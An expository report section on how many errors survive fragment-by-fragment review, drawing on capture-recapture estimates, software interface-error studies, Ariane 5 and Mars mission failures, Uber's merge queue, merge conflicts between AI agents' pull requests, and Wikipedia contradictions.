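An auditor doesn't know how many errors the artifact originally contained, so they can't apply the formula for remaining errors directly. But if two people have reviewed the same text, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of that number. This method is called capture–recapture, and biologists use it to count animals. To count the fish in a lake, they catch some, mark and release them, and later make a second catch. If a quarter of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish.

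For reviewers, suppose one finds n₁ errors, the other finds n₂, and m errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found m of the first reviewer's n₁ errors, which suggests a detection rate of m/n₁. If that rate holds for all the errors in the text, the total is n₂ divided by m/n₁:

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m.

While preparing Vero, Ye and colleagues had two AI agents search its specifications for defects that a computer could confirm, such as a requirement that no program could meet. One agent found 33 defects and the other found 30. They had 25 in common, so together they found 38 different defects. The estimated total is 33 × 30 / 25 = 39.6, or about 40. Taken at face value, this means both agents missed about two defects.

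That estimate is probably too low, because the formula assumes that the two reviewers' chances of finding a defect are unrelated. If some defects are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone, both reviewers find the easy ones. Their lists then overlap heavily, so the formula estimates that they missed very few defects.

The table's example of 5,000 errors shows how far off the estimate can be. In the column where half the errors are easy and half are hard, each of two reviewers finds 3,000, and 2,250 are on both lists. The estimated total is 3,000 × 3,000 / 2,250 = 4,000. The reviewers have found 3,750 different errors, so the estimate implies that 250 remain, when 1,250 do. With 20% of the errors invisible, the lists have the same lengths and the same overlap, so the estimate is again 4,000, which in that case is exactly the number of errors reviewers can see.

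The two agents that audited Vero were likely to share blind spots of this kind. Both were language models using the same method, which cannot detect a specification that describes the wrong behavior if programs can meet it. Some of the defects also had a common cause, and 16 of the 38 were in a single repository. An agent that notices a common cause may find many defects at once, so 25 shared defects are weaker evidence than 25 separate discoveries.

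Two very different checks can push the estimate the other way. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) checked 300 formal specifications of programming problems in two ways. A human reviewer compared each specification with the problem's plain-language description, and AI agents tried to prove that two formal versions of the specification agreed. The reviewer found 12 errors and the proof attempts exposed 5, including 3 that the reviewer also found. The estimated total is 12 × 5 / 3 = 20, while the two checks together found 14.

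Nine of the errors the reviewer found were in specifications for which the agents had already completed the proof. The proof attempts could not have caught these errors, because both formal versions contained the same misunderstanding and so agreed with each other. This makes the overlap smaller and the estimate higher than they would be for two similar checks. Errors that neither method can detect lower the estimate, so the true total could be above or below 20. The sample is also tiny. With the same two totals, an overlap of 2 would give an estimate of 30, and an overlap of 4 would give 15.

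The two checks differ in ways that make the estimate unreliable, but those differences also make it useful to run both. The proof attempts exposed a clause that had looked right to the reviewer. The proof language grouped it differently than the reviewer had, so the specification rejected every answer. A second human reader might well have misread the clause the same way.

Wang and colleagues also had two people review specifications written by their AI models. The reviewers agreed on all 20 specifications that they both reviewed, and found the same two errors. The formula gives 2 × 2 / 2 = 2 errors in total, which suggests that they missed none. But both reviewers used the same list of questions, and the formula would give the same result if they had both missed the same errors.

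## How many errors lie between the fragments

The estimate of 300 interface errors above assumes a fault rate of 1%. Researchers can also measure the share of interface errors in real projects, because programmers often record what was wrong when they fix an error. In three studies of large programs from the 1970s to the early 1990s, interface errors, meaning those that involved more than one part of a program, made up 39%, 49% and 68% of the errors studied. The share that no reviewer of a single fragment could have seen is probably lower, because these figures include errors that a careful reader could have found by looking up what the fragment relies on.

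### A satellite planning program

Basili and Perricone (1982), in *Software Errors and Complexity*, studied a program of about 90,000 lines for planning satellite missions. They analysed 370 modules, mostly short FORTRAN subroutines. Over 33 months, from coding through maintenance, the programmers filled in a form for each change they made. They reported 215 errors in 96 of the modules.

Basili and Perricone classed an error as an interface error if it involved a structure outside the module that the module used. Examples are calling another subroutine incorrectly or wrongly declaring a block of data that several modules share. Some errors fitted more than one category and were counted more than once, which brought the total to 222. Of these, 87 (39%) were interface errors. Mistakes in calculation were the next largest category, at 19%.

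A reviewer might have caught some of the 87 errors. For example, a module might pass two values to a subroutine that expects three. The call may look fine by itself, but a reviewer whose sources include the subroutine's description can see that a value is missing, which makes the error local. In 33 of the 87 cases, the programmer had left something out, and the researchers gave a missing value in a call as one example. Many modern compilers reject such a call before anyone reviews it.

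In the same study, Basili and Perricone counted repeated slips with a single cause as one error and found that programmers had corrected 155 of the 174 errors (89%) by changing only one module. This seems to suggest that few errors lie between modules, but an error can be easy to fix in one place and still impossible to see from there, like the confusion of mean and peak demand in the power grid example.

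Modules with up to 50 executable lines had 16 errors per thousand lines, while those with more than 200 had 6.4. Basili and Perricone thought the most plausible explanation was that interface errors are spread evenly across modules of every size, so short modules have more of them per line. They also suggested that programmers may have taken more care over long modules, or that long modules still contained many undiscovered errors. The first explanation would support the earlier calculation, in which cutting an artifact into smaller fragments adds interface errors.

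### What remained after review at AT&T

An organisation planning an audit most needs to know what errors remain after reviewers have approved every fragment. Perry and Stieg (1992) come close to measuring this in *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System*, which surveys AT&T developers about one release of a system with at least a million lines of code. Between three and fifteen colleagues had formally reviewed each design, three to five had reviewed the code, and developers had tested the units at a low level. AT&T began recording faults only when the later testing phases started, so the recorded faults had all survived these reviews and tests.

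Developers assigned each design or coding fault to one of 22 types. Perry and Stieg, using Basili and Perricone's definition, treated 16 of the types as interface faults, and these made up 49% of the faults. They describe the division as rough. Faults of some of the 16 types, such as poor error handling, could easily lie within one fragment. The share falls to about 38% if we count only the types whose descriptions mention interfaces, shared data, other parts of the system or other people's changes. On the other hand, developers thought a formal interface specification would have prevented some faults outside the 16 types.

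Three of the types resemble interaction errors:

- unexpected dependencies on other parts of the system (8.0% of faults)
- race conditions, in which parts of a program fail to coordinate their use of shared data (4.3%)
- unknown interactions, in which a developer involved another part of the system without realising it (0.7%)

Together they account for 13% of the faults, though some of the unexpected dependencies may really have been interface errors. Race conditions were the hardest type to track down. Developers could reproduce only 12% of them at will, compared with about two-thirds of all the faults.

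Perry and Stieg also asked developers how each fault could best have been prevented. Where developers chose stricter enforcement of guidelines for code inspection and automated checking, 67% of the faults were implementation faults, meaning faults inside a module. Where they chose formal interface specifications, 74% were interface faults. These answers are opinions, some given nine months after the repair, and about a third of the questionnaires were never returned. Still, the developers who had fixed the faults mostly did not think better inspection was the remedy for interface faults.

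The highest share of interface faults comes from Perry and Evangelist's 1987 update of *An Empirical Study of Software Interface Faults*, which completed their analysis of another set of faults. According to Perry and Stieg, interface faults made up 68% of the faults in that study, which also covered a large real-time system and used the same definition.

### Errors between teams

Lutz looked at more dangerous errors in a 1993 study, which The Morning Paper summarises in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017). During integration and system testing, engineers had found 87 of these errors in the Voyager spacecraft and 122 in Galileo. Each could have had significant or catastrophic effects.

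In 52% of the Voyager cases and 47% of the Galileo cases, the software had the required function but performed it wrongly. The rest were interface faults, omitted operations, and wrong limits or conditions, so interface faults must have made up less than 48% of the cases on Voyager and less than 53% on Galileo.

Lutz also traced the interface faults to human mistakes, overwhelmingly poor communication between a development team and another group, often the systems engineers, and rarely within a team. An audit that gives each discipline its own fragment would put the boundaries where people talk to each other least. Lutz recommended finding a way "to modularize responsibility in a development project without modularizing communication".

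Missing requirements were another common cause, involved in nearly half of the safety-related errors that came from a failure to recognise requirements. A reviewer who compares a fragment with its written requirements will approve code that leaves out something nobody wrote down. Such an error may involve no other fragment, so a count of interface errors understates what fragment reviewers are likely to miss.

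Other studies also find that misunderstanding is a larger problem than careless coding, but they don't separate interface errors clearly enough to show what share of all errors they make up. NASA (2013) reported an internal review in which most of 130 root causes came from an inadequate understanding of a function or an interface. It Will Never Work in Theory's *A case history analysis of software error cause-effect relationships* (2022) summarises a 1991 study in which misunderstood interfaces accounted for two major patterns of error, but the study covered only four products.

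Accidents reveal errors that got past every check. Leveson concluded that in almost all software-related aerospace accidents, the software did what its designers intended, but the intended behaviour was unsafe for the system as a whole (summarised in The Morning Paper's *The role of software in spacecraft accidents*, 2017). The evidence is limited because, as Leveson notes, several accident reports blamed the software without investigating how it was developed.

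### How Ariane 5 was lost

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up soon after its first launch in 1996. Its on-board computer steered by readings from an inertial reference unit, which measures a rocket's motion, and a second unit was there as a backup. Engineers had reused the units' software from the earlier Ariane 4. Easterbrook (2005) reconstructs the failure in a set of lecture slides, and the main steps were these:

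1. A routine that aligns the unit before launch kept running after lift-off. On Ariane 4 this had been useful when controllers paused the countdown in its last seconds.
2. The routine produced a number too large for the space the program had reserved for it. An analysis for Ariane 4 had shown that this was physically impossible on that rocket, and engineers had left out the code to handle it in order to save processing time. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster.
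3. The software treated the overflow as a random hardware fault and shut the unit down so that the backup could take over. But the backup ran the same software and had already failed in the same way.
4. The unit sent out a diagnostic message, which the on-board computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket veered off course and began to disintegrate.

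The clearest interface error is in step 4, where one fragment sent a diagnostic message to another that was written to receive measurements. Either fragment could look reasonable to a reviewer who had not seen the other.

The overflow in step 2 is harder to classify. The reused software was written for one rocket's speeds and received another's, which makes the overflow an interface error. But if a reviewer had been given Ariane 5's planned flight path, the error would have been local, because the reviewer could have calculated the largest possible value and found that it didn't fit. An audit's organisers therefore partly decide which errors are local when they choose what to give each reviewer.

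Step 3 is closest to an interaction error. Shutting down a faulty unit is sensible when the other unit is healthy, but both units followed the same rule and shut down, leaving the rocket with no guidance. In later advice based on software incidents, NASA recommends that designers guard first against software that behaves wrongly, and then against software that stops producing output.

Two NASA missions to Mars failed in 1999 even though people had taken some of the right precautions. Mars Climate Orbiter was lost because ground software reported the effect of thruster firings in imperial units and the navigators expected metric ones. A written interface specification existed, but investigators quoted in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's found that it was "not properly used" in developing and testing the ground software. The specification had turned an interface error into a local one that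 people still missed, although a reviewer could have found it by checking the ground software alone against the specification.

Mars Polar Lander was probably lost because its landing sensors sent a false signal as the legs unfolded, which made the software shut off the engines too early. Engineers analysing possible failures had identified this glitch before the landing. The mission's safety team had asked about the right interface, but it accepted the contractor's description of one side of it, the software's design and testing, and had no concerns. The software turned out not to work as intended.

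### Changes that cross module boundaries

More recently, Kouroshfar, Mirakhorli and colleagues asked in *A Study on the Role of Software Architecture in the Evolution* whether a file is more likely to need bug fixes after it has changed together with files in other modules. They studied the change histories of six open-source projects and one commercial system. For each file, they counted the changes over three months that also touched another module and those that also touched another file in the same module. They then counted the file's bug fixes over the next three months.

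Changes across modules were more strongly associated with later defects than changes within a module in nearly every comparison. In one analysis of the database HBase, each doubling of cross-module changes was associated with about 77% more expected defects, after the researchers controlled for file size. In that analysis, changes within a module had no detectable association with defects.

Most of the projects had no reliable record of their architecture, so the researchers used several automatic methods to divide the files into modules. The methods gave similar results except for the coarsest, which used only top-level folders. With that method, changes within a module had a slightly stronger association than cross-module changes in two projects. In one of these, Camel, a single folder held nearly 65% of the files, so many changes that crossed a module boundary would have counted as internal.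 In Hadoop, whose main developers had confirmed the division into modules, cross-module changes again had the stronger association.

This is a correlation, and it doesn't measure the share of defects that lie between modules. Changes that span modules may simply be harder to make. Kouroshfar and colleagues suggest that developers usually know only a few modules well and so find it hard to foresee the effects of a wider change.

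### How many conditions it takes to cause a failure

Another line of research counts the conditions that must coincide before a program fails. Wallace and Kuhn analysed 15 years of recalls caused by software in *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*. In a 2004 study with Gallo, they found that most of the failures they examined needed only one or two conditions.

A program with 20 on/off settings has over a million possible configurations, but there are only 760 ways to choose two settings and their values. Testers can cover all 760 with fewer than a dozen well-chosen tests, and those tests will trigger any failure that depends on just one or two settings.

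The number of conditions that trigger a failure can differ from the number of fragments involved, so we can't conclude that most errors involve only one or two fragments. A condition is a fact about the situation in which the program runs, and a single condition can set off a failure that passes through many fragments. The Ariane 5 failure required only an unusually high horizontal speed. Two conditions can also meet inside one fragment, as when a formula fails only if both of its inputs are zero.

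The finding is more encouraging for testers who run the combined model than for reviewers who read its fragments. In the toy world model, a lockdown alone sets off the alternating power cuts, so a tester could find them without knowing which fragments were involved. But a simulation only shows what the model does, so someone still has to notice that the real city would behave differently.

### Why the shares differ

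| Study | Errors counted | Share that were interface errors |
|---|---|---|
| Basili and Perricone | Errors in a satellite planning program, from coding to maintenance | 39% |
| Perry and Stieg | Design and coding faults found after review and unit testing | 49%, or about 38% on a stricter count |
| Perry and Evangelist | Faults in a large real-time system | 68% |
| Lutz, Voyager | Safety-related errors found in integration and system testing | less than 48% |
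| Lutz, Galileo | The same | less than 53% |

Part of the variation comes from judgement about what counts as an interface. Basili and Perricone warn that another analyst might have sorted their errors differently, and the stricter count of the same AT&T data changes the result by 11 percentage points.

The timing of the count may matter even more. Reviews and tests of individual fragments remove local errors and leave most interface errors in place, so interface errors make up a growing share of what remains. In the earlier example, with 300 interface errors and reviewers who each catch 60% of the local errors, the interface share rises like this:

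| Reviewers per fragment | Local errors left | Interface errors left | Interface share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 300 | 6% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 300 | 13% |
| 2 | 800 | 300 | 27% |
| 4 | 128 | 300 | 70% |

A high share can therefore result from effective fragment review or from a great many interface errors, and the percentage alone doesn't distinguish the two.

Running the same arithmetic backwards gives an estimate of the share of AT&T's errors that were interface errors before review and unit testing. If those steps had removed 60% of the local errors and none of the interface errors, a share of 49% afterwards would imply about 28% at the start. If they had removed 90% of the local errors, the starting share would have been about 9%. Nobody recorded the faults that AT&T's reviewers caught, so the true starting share is unknown.

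## Approved edits that conflict once combined

Authors keep correcting and extending the fragments of a large artifact while people audit it, and each edit needs its own approval. A reviewer judges an edit against a snapshot of the artifact from when the author started work, which doesn't include the other edits that colleagues are approving at the same time. Two edits can each be correct for the snapshot but conflict when combined, so an audit can add new cross-fragment errors.

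*Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* (2023) has a simple example, based on a real case in Jsoup, a Java library for processing web pages. A piece of code calls the same clean-up function twice to remove extra spaces from a text, though one call would be enough. Two developers notice this, and each deletes a different call. Either edit alone leaves one call, and the program works as before. The two edits are on different lines, so version-control software merges them without reporting a conflict. The merged program has no call, so the extra spaces stay in.

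The toy world model could go wrong in the same way. Suppose both teams discover the confusion between mean and peak demand. The epidemiologists change their output from the mean, 1,000 megawatts, to the peak, 1,400. Meanwhile, the engineers start multiplying the number they receive by 1.4. Either correction alone would fix the model. With both, the grid fragment uses a peak of 1,960 megawatts and predicts a shortage of 760 megawatts when the real one is 200.

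A conflict can also involve a rule that nobody wrote down. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, describe a program that keeps prices in a database. One programmer adds a cache, which stores recently used prices to avoid repeated lookups, and makes the existing update function clear a cached price whenever it changes. Another programmer, working from a snapshot without the cache, adds a function that changes many prices at once, directly in the database. After the merge, someone looks up an item at 100, the new function cuts the price to 80, and the next lookup still returns 100. The first edit had in effect introduced a rule that every price change must clear the cached price, and the second edit did not follow it.

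Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, sort conflicts into three layers:

- In a textual conflict, two people have changed the same lines, or one has deleted what the other edited. Version-control software refuses to merge the edits until somebody sorts this out.
- In a build conflict, the edits merge but the result does not compile. According to two studies summarised in *Combining Example-Based and Rule-Based Program Transformations to Resolve Build Conflicts* (2025), this mostly happens when one edit removes or changes a declaration that the other still refers to.
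- In a semantic conflict, the merged program compiles and runs but behaves wrongly, as in the examples above.

Semantic conflicts are the dangerous ones for an audit because nothing stops the merge. Code review finds some of them, but review alone may miss a considerable number (*Using Information Flow to estimate interference between developers same method contributions*, 2024). Tests find a semantic conflict only if somebody has written a test for the right case. For the price cache, that test would read a price, change it with the new function, and read it again.

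### How often approved changes conflict at Uber

Uber keeps the code for its iPhone apps in one large repository and the code for its Android apps in another. Reviewers approve each change before an engineer submits it. Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Master Green at Scale*, measured how often such changes conflict over nine months. They call changes potentially conflicting if they touch the same logical parts of the repository. A group of n such changes has a real conflict if all of the following are true:

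1. The first n − 1 changes together do not break the main version of the code.
2. The nth change, applied alone, does not break it either.
3. All n changes together do break it.

A change breaks the main version if it makes a build step fail, such as compiling or passing the tests. The chance of a real conflict was 5% with two potentially conflicting changes and 40% with sixteen.

A simple model helps in reading these figures. Suppose the newest change has the same chance q of conflicting with each earlier change, and that these conflicts are independent. The chance of at least one conflict is then

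1 − (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹.

If each change after the first had a 5% chance of causing a conflict, as with two changes, the chance of at least one conflict among sixteen changes would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. The observed 40% corresponds to a chance of about 3.3% per added change, so the risk grew more slowly than expected from the two-change rate.

One possible reason is that some changes are much more prone to conflict than others. If half of all changes had a 10% chance of conflicting with each earlier change and the other half had no chance, the average for two changes would still be 5%. For sixteen changes, it would be half of 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 40%. That matches Uber's figure, but many other mixtures would too. The definition may also lower the figure, because it excludes groups whose earlier changes already break the code when combined.

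At Uber, changes based on older copies of the main version were also more likely to break it. A change that was one to ten hours behind when its author submitted it had a 10% to 20% chance of doing so. Some of these breakages were probably ordinary bugs, since Uber ran its full set of tests only after adding a change. But the increase with age is what we would expect if conflicts caused many of them.

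Shortly before the launch of a new version of Uber's app for riders, engineers added hundreds of changes within minutes. Each change had passed its tests, but together they made the app substantially slower. Engineers spent hours finding the changes responsible, and the launch was considerably delayed. In one week before Uber introduced a remedy, the main version of the iPhone code passed all its checks only 52% of the time.

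### Testing each change on top of those ahead of it

Uber's remedy is SubmitQueue, a merge queue that tests each approved change on top of the changes ahead of it. A change joins the main version only if the combination passes.

The simplest queue handles one change at a time, which is far too slow for a large company. If each test takes 30 minutes, a thousand changes take over 20 days. Testing changes in batches is quicker, but one bad change can make a whole batch fail. Google's Chromium project used a version of batching, and after a failure its engineers had to work out by hand which change had caused it.

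SubmitQueue instead guesses how the earlier tests will turn out and runs the later ones in parallel. Suppose three changes are waiting, and any of them might conflict with the others. The system may need up to seven different builds, where a build means compiling and testing one combination. For illustration, say that each change passes by itself 90% of the time and that the second has a 5% chance of conflicting with the first. By the formulas of Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, the chance that the system will need each build is:

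| Changes in the build | When the system needs the result | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always | 100% |
| 1 and 2 | Change 1 passes | 90% |
| 2 | Change 1 fails | 10% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Change 1 passes, and so does change 2 on top of it | 76.5% |
| 1 and 3 | Change 1 passes, but change 2 fails on top of it | 13.5% |
| 2 and 3 | Change 1 fails and change 2 passes | 9% |
| 3 | Changes 1 and 2 both fail | 1% |

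For n changes, there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible builds. Three changes have seven, but the system will use the results of only three. If it runs the three builds it is most likely to need in parallel, it can decide on all three changes in the time of a single build about three times out of four. With hundreds of changes waiting, the system has to choose carefully which builds to run. It predicts which changes will pass and which will conflict from about 100 features, including the size of the change, the author's record and the results of earlier builds.

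It also works out which changes cannot affect each other. The code consists of units called targets, and each target gets a fingerprint calculated from its own source files and from the fingerprints of the targets it depends on. An edit to one target therefore alters the fingerprint of everything that relies on it. If two changes alter the same target, the system treats them as potentially conflicting, and otherwise it can usually test them separately. (A change that adds a new dependency needs a further check.)

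An audit could borrow this idea by having the tool that records sign-offs also record which fragments each one depends on. An edit to the epidemic fragment could then automatically reopen the approval of the grid fragment. This would help only if the list of dependencies was complete.

By 2019 SubmitQueue had been running for over a year, and Ananthanarayanan and colleagues report that the main versions had passed all their checks throughout. But the system wasted a lot of computing. *CI at Scale* (Juloori, Lin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it abandoned 40% to 65% of builds before they finished, because newer ones looked more useful. Small changes also had to wait behind large ones.

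Uber has since reduced both problems. The system now predicts how long each build will take and skips builds it is unlikely to need. A small change can overtake a large one if the small change gets the same result with and without the large one. According to Juloori and colleagues, these improvements cut the testing system's use of resources by about 53%, processor time by 44% and the longest waits (the 95th percentile) by 37%. *Slashing CI Costs at Uber* (Lin, Juloori and Williams, 2025) reports that builds per change fell from 5.4 to 2.0 for the Android code and from 4.9 to 2.6 for the iPhone code. Lin and colleagues expect the pressure to return, because engineers with AI coding assistants submit changes faster, which leaves more conflicting changes in the queue at once.

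GitHub, GitLab and Airbnb also have merge queues, so the method is well established in software. But a queue catches only the errors its tests check for. It would have prevented the slowdown of the riders' app only if a build step had measured the app's speed. It also wouldn't detect that two correct-looking definitions of "daily demand" differ unless somebody had written a test comparing the combined model with the real grid.

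The method also depends on checks being easy to repeat. Uber can run two or more builds per change because the builds are automated, but experts cannot reread a fragment for every combination of pending edits. An audit could use a merge queue for automated checks, such as tests and proofs, but the human sign-offs would still refer to older snapshots.

### Merges that look clean

Uber's 5% covers only potentially conflicting changes, and it may include textual conflicts. For an audit, it is more useful to know how often merges without textual conflicts still go wrong. In *Proactive Detection of Collaboration Conflicts*, Brun, Holmes and colleagues (2011) studied past merges in nine open-source projects. Three had test suites the researchers could run: the version-control system Git, the programming language Perl and the storage system Voldemort.

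Developers of these three projects had made 1,694 merges. Textual conflicts stopped 266 of them. Of the 1,428 that merged cleanly, 24 then failed to build and 109 failed tests, which makes 133, or 9.3%. Put another way, version-control software had raised no alarm about a third of the 399 conflicts. (The paper's text describes that third as a share of the clean merges, but its table of counts gives 9.3%.)

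About 5% of clean merges failed in Git, 16% in Voldemort and 34% in Perl. Some of these failures may not have been conflicts. Brun and colleagues assume for simplicity that developers save their work only when all tests pass. If a test was already failing on one side, the merge would have looked like the cause.

The same group built a tool called Crystal, described further in *Early Detection of Collaboration Conflicts and Risks*, by Brun, Holmes and colleagues (2013). Crystal merges colleagues' saved work in the background, builds it, runs the tests, and warns them of conflicts before they publish the work. In the extended study, textual conflicts lasted three days on average before developers resolved them. A warning on the first day would reach developers while they still remember the assumptions behind their edits.

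### Conflicts between AI agents

AI agents now write many changes at once, often to the same code. Xu and colleagues looked at 33,596 pull requests that agents had submitted to 2,807 repositories. About 79% were open at the same time as another agent-written request in the same repository. The researchers took one such pair from each of several hundred repositories and tried to merge the two requests. They found textual conflicts in 19.8% of pairs written by the same kind of agent and 41.7% of pairs written by different kinds, such as Codex and Cursor, though the second figure is based on only 115 pairs. In about 42% of the conflicts that Git reported, one agent had deleted a file that the other had edited, or both had created the same file with different contents.

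Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AgenticFlict*, merged 107,026 agent-written pull requests with the main version of the code and found textual conflicts in 27.7%. That figure overstates the conflict rate for agents' work in general, because they included only requests that were still open or that maintainers had closed without merging. About 10% of changes of around 2 lines conflicted, compared with nearly 30% of changes of around 25 lines. This doesn't make splitting an edit into small pieces safer overall, because there are more pieces and each can conflict.

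Both studies counted only textual conflicts, which software catches. To study conflicts that it misses, Xia and colleagues gave AI agents pairs of tasks taken from the history of Django, a widely used web framework. The agents worked without seeing each other's changes. The researchers ran the same tests on each patch alone and on the two combined, and counted only tests that passed on each patch but failed on the combination. Such a failure occurred once in 834 runs on 417 pairs of tasks.

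The first version of the experiment seemed to show many more conflicts, partly because the researchers tested each patch alone on only its own task's tests but tested the combination on both sets. If a patch broke the other task's tests by itself, the failure appeared only in the combined test and looked like a conflict. Nearly all the conflicts disappeared once the researchers ran the full set of tests every time and discarded the agents' edits to test files.

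In a further experiment, Xia and colleagues created conflicts on purpose. A script changed one of 12 real Django functions, for example by renaming it or adding a required argument, while an agent wrote code that used the old version. The combination failed in 105 of 108 runs (97%). When the agent received a short message describing the change, it avoided the problem in 82% of runs. Xia and colleagues stress that these rates do not show how often such conflicts occur in practice. The message was also a complete and accurate description of a finished change, which people can rarely give in the middle of a job.

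| Study | What was combined | Share that failed together |
|---|---|---|
| Ananthanarayanan and colleagues | Two changes to the same parts of Uber's apps | 5% |
| Brun and colleagues | Textually clean merges in three open-source projects | 9.3% |
| Xia and colleagues | Agents' patches for two tasks from Django's history | 0.1% |
| Xia and colleagues | Agents' patches with a deliberate change to a function they use | 97% |

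The large gap between the second and third rows has several likely causes. Brun and colleagues ran each project's test suite, while Xia and colleagues ran only the tests for the two tasks, so they would have missed a fault elsewhere in Django. A merge in an open-source project can also combine many days of work from each side. And the Django tasks came from changes that people had already reviewed and merged, so developers may have resolved any conflicts between them before the experiment began. Xia and colleagues favour this last explanation. If they are right, ordinary development resolves many conflicts before anyone records them, but this depends on people seeing both changes.

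Agents can also talk to each other, with mixed results so far. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents compatible features that required changes to overlapping code and let them exchange messages. Pairs built on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed both features in 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that did both jobs. Messages reduced the number of textual conflicts but did not raise the success rate, because the agents got better at avoiding edits to the same lines without agreeing on how the code should behave. The overlap was deliberate. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

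A more recent study, *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), suggests that teams of agents can work well if one oversees the rest. The agents rebuilt whole programs. On one program, a main agent with several subagents passed 85% to 93% of the tests, depending on the group of features, while a single agent passed 33% to 83%. Conflicts still occurred. On another program, a subagent called another subagent's module with an argument that the module did not accept, and 34 tests failed until a third subagent fixed the problem. The main agent re-checked nearly every change to shared code, but mostly with stored inputs, so it could miss problems that only new inputs would reveal. Of 197 tests that stopped passing after certain edits, 108 never passed again.

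### Wikipedia, where nothing tests the combined text

Wikipedia has no equivalent of a software build. When an editor changes an article, people who follow that article may check the edit, but no routine step compares the new sentence with the rest of the encyclopedia. Contradictory statements may be old, written years apart by editors who each looked at a single page.

In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) estimated how many statements in English Wikipedia contradict another statement there. They took 700 short factual statements at random from a November 2024 copy and used CLAIRE, a tool they had built on a language model, to search the encyclopedia for passages that might contradict each one. CLAIRE flagged 44 statements, and people confirmed that 23 of them (3.3% of the sample) contradicted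 something else in Wikipedia.

The researchers put the rate between 1.6% and 5.0%, with 99% confidence, which would be roughly 38 to 122 million statements across the whole encyclopedia. They treat the figure as a lower bound because nobody looked for contradictions among the 656 statements that the tool had passed. The tool may well have missed some, since it classified only 69% of cases correctly on a separate test set of difficult, human-labelled cases.

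However, the 3.3% includes true statements that contradict a false one, so it is not the share of statements that are false.

In one example, François de Bourbon-Montpensier became the first duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table elsewhere in Wikipedia wrongly dates the title's creation to 1492, the year he was born. Someone checking a claim about the title may find either date first, see that it agrees with the claim, and stop there. In FEVEROUS, a research dataset of claims that people have checked against Wikipedia, Semnani and colleagues found that 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported also conflict with something else in the encyclopedia.

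Semnani and colleagues observed that people are generally good at judging whether two passages conflict but struggle to find the passages. In their trial, eight experienced editors each spent 30 minutes looking for inconsistencies in one article with the researchers' own tool, CLAIRE, and 30 minutes on a different article with search engines, chatbots or any other tools they liked. The editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies with CLAIRE. The trial was small, and the researchers had chosen articles that they knew contained several inconsistencies. Still, it suggests that an audit could use software to propose pairs of passages and people to judge them. That is far less work than having people compare all of the roughly 50 million pairs in a set of 10,000 fragments.

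### Many contradictions are local errors

The Châtellerault table is wrong, and the contradiction revealed the mistake. A reviewer who had checked the table against a good history book would have found it without opening any other article, so it is a local error as this report uses the term.

Most of the contradictions seem to be of this kind. Semnani and colleagues classified 331 inconsistent statements from a larger collection, drawn from articles that Wikipedia's editors consider especially important. In 54.7% of them, the conflicting passages gave different numbers, and in nearly half of those cases the numbers differed by just one, often in a date. Another 17.5% were logical contradictions, such as a direct denial of a claim on another page.

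The clearest exceptions are the 10.6% that came from different definitions of a term and the 2.1% from different ways of categorising something. Both sides may be right under their own definitions or categories, as with mean and peak demand, so these are much closer to interface errors, and checking sources would not expose them.

It also would not always settle a disagreement about a number. If two articles rely on respectable books that give different dates, each article can match its source, and a reviewer who sees only one article and its book has no reason to object. Semnani and colleagues do not report how often this happens.

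Wikipedia's 3.3% is therefore a poor estimate of how many cross-fragment errors a world model would contain. The figure is better evidence that comparing fragments can find local errors that earlier readers missed, including errors that look right to anyone reading the fragment alone. But comparison works only where two fragments cover the same fact. Programmers and modellers usually try to store each quantity in one place, which prevents contradictions but also removes the second copy that would have exposed a mistake.

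### When more editors help

Kittur and Kraut (2008), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds in Wikipedia*, found that adding editors improved an article only when the editors coordinated in a suitable way, and harmed it when they didn't.

One study compared two ways of coordinating editors. In one, editors plan the article by discussing it. In the other, a small group does most of the writing, creating a structure that others can add to. Concentrating the work helped more when an article had many editors, but discussion did not become more helpful. Both methods helped most while an article was still taking shape.

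*Coordination in Collective Intelligence*, a follow-up by Kittur, Lee and Kraut, links the benefit of adding editors to how closely their tasks depend on one another. More editors bring more effort, but they also need more coordination. Editors can fix spelling in separate paragraphs with almost no coordination, but they need a lot to decide how an article should be organised.

Both studies concern the quality of individual articles, so they do not show whether more editors would reduce contradictions between articles. For an audit, they suggest that extra reviewers help most with fragments that people can judge separately. When fragments depend heavily on each other, a small group that knows all of them may do better than many people who each know one.

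## Formal specifications approved one by one

Contradictions in Wikipedia can last for years because no routine step compares one article with another. Recent audits have also found many errors in formal specifications that had already passed review. These specifications should be easier to keep consistent, since people write them in languages precise enough for a computer to reason about, but people still have to approve each one.

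### What the reviewer has to judge

Ye and colleagues illustrate the format of Vero, their benchmark of verified software, with a small bank program. One of the program's specifications requires that, for every account number and every ledger, if the account is not yet in the ledger, its balance is zero after the program creates it.

Vero uses Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid and that the program therefore meets this specification, but it cannot check whether the specification is what the bank wanted. Lean would also accept a proof for a program that emptied everybody else's account whenever a customer opened a new one, because that program would meet the specification too.

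For the AUXSPEC problems, Wang and colleagues mainly asked their reviewer whether each specification allows exactly the inputs that the problem description allows, and whether it includes every condition that the description places on the answer. Both questions require comparing formal text with ordinary language, so a proof cannot settle them. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the same limit in their benchmark of verified bug fixes. *SoK* (2026), a survey of tools for verifying cryptographic proof systems, warns that a proof of a misstated theorem passes the checker "while establishing nothing".

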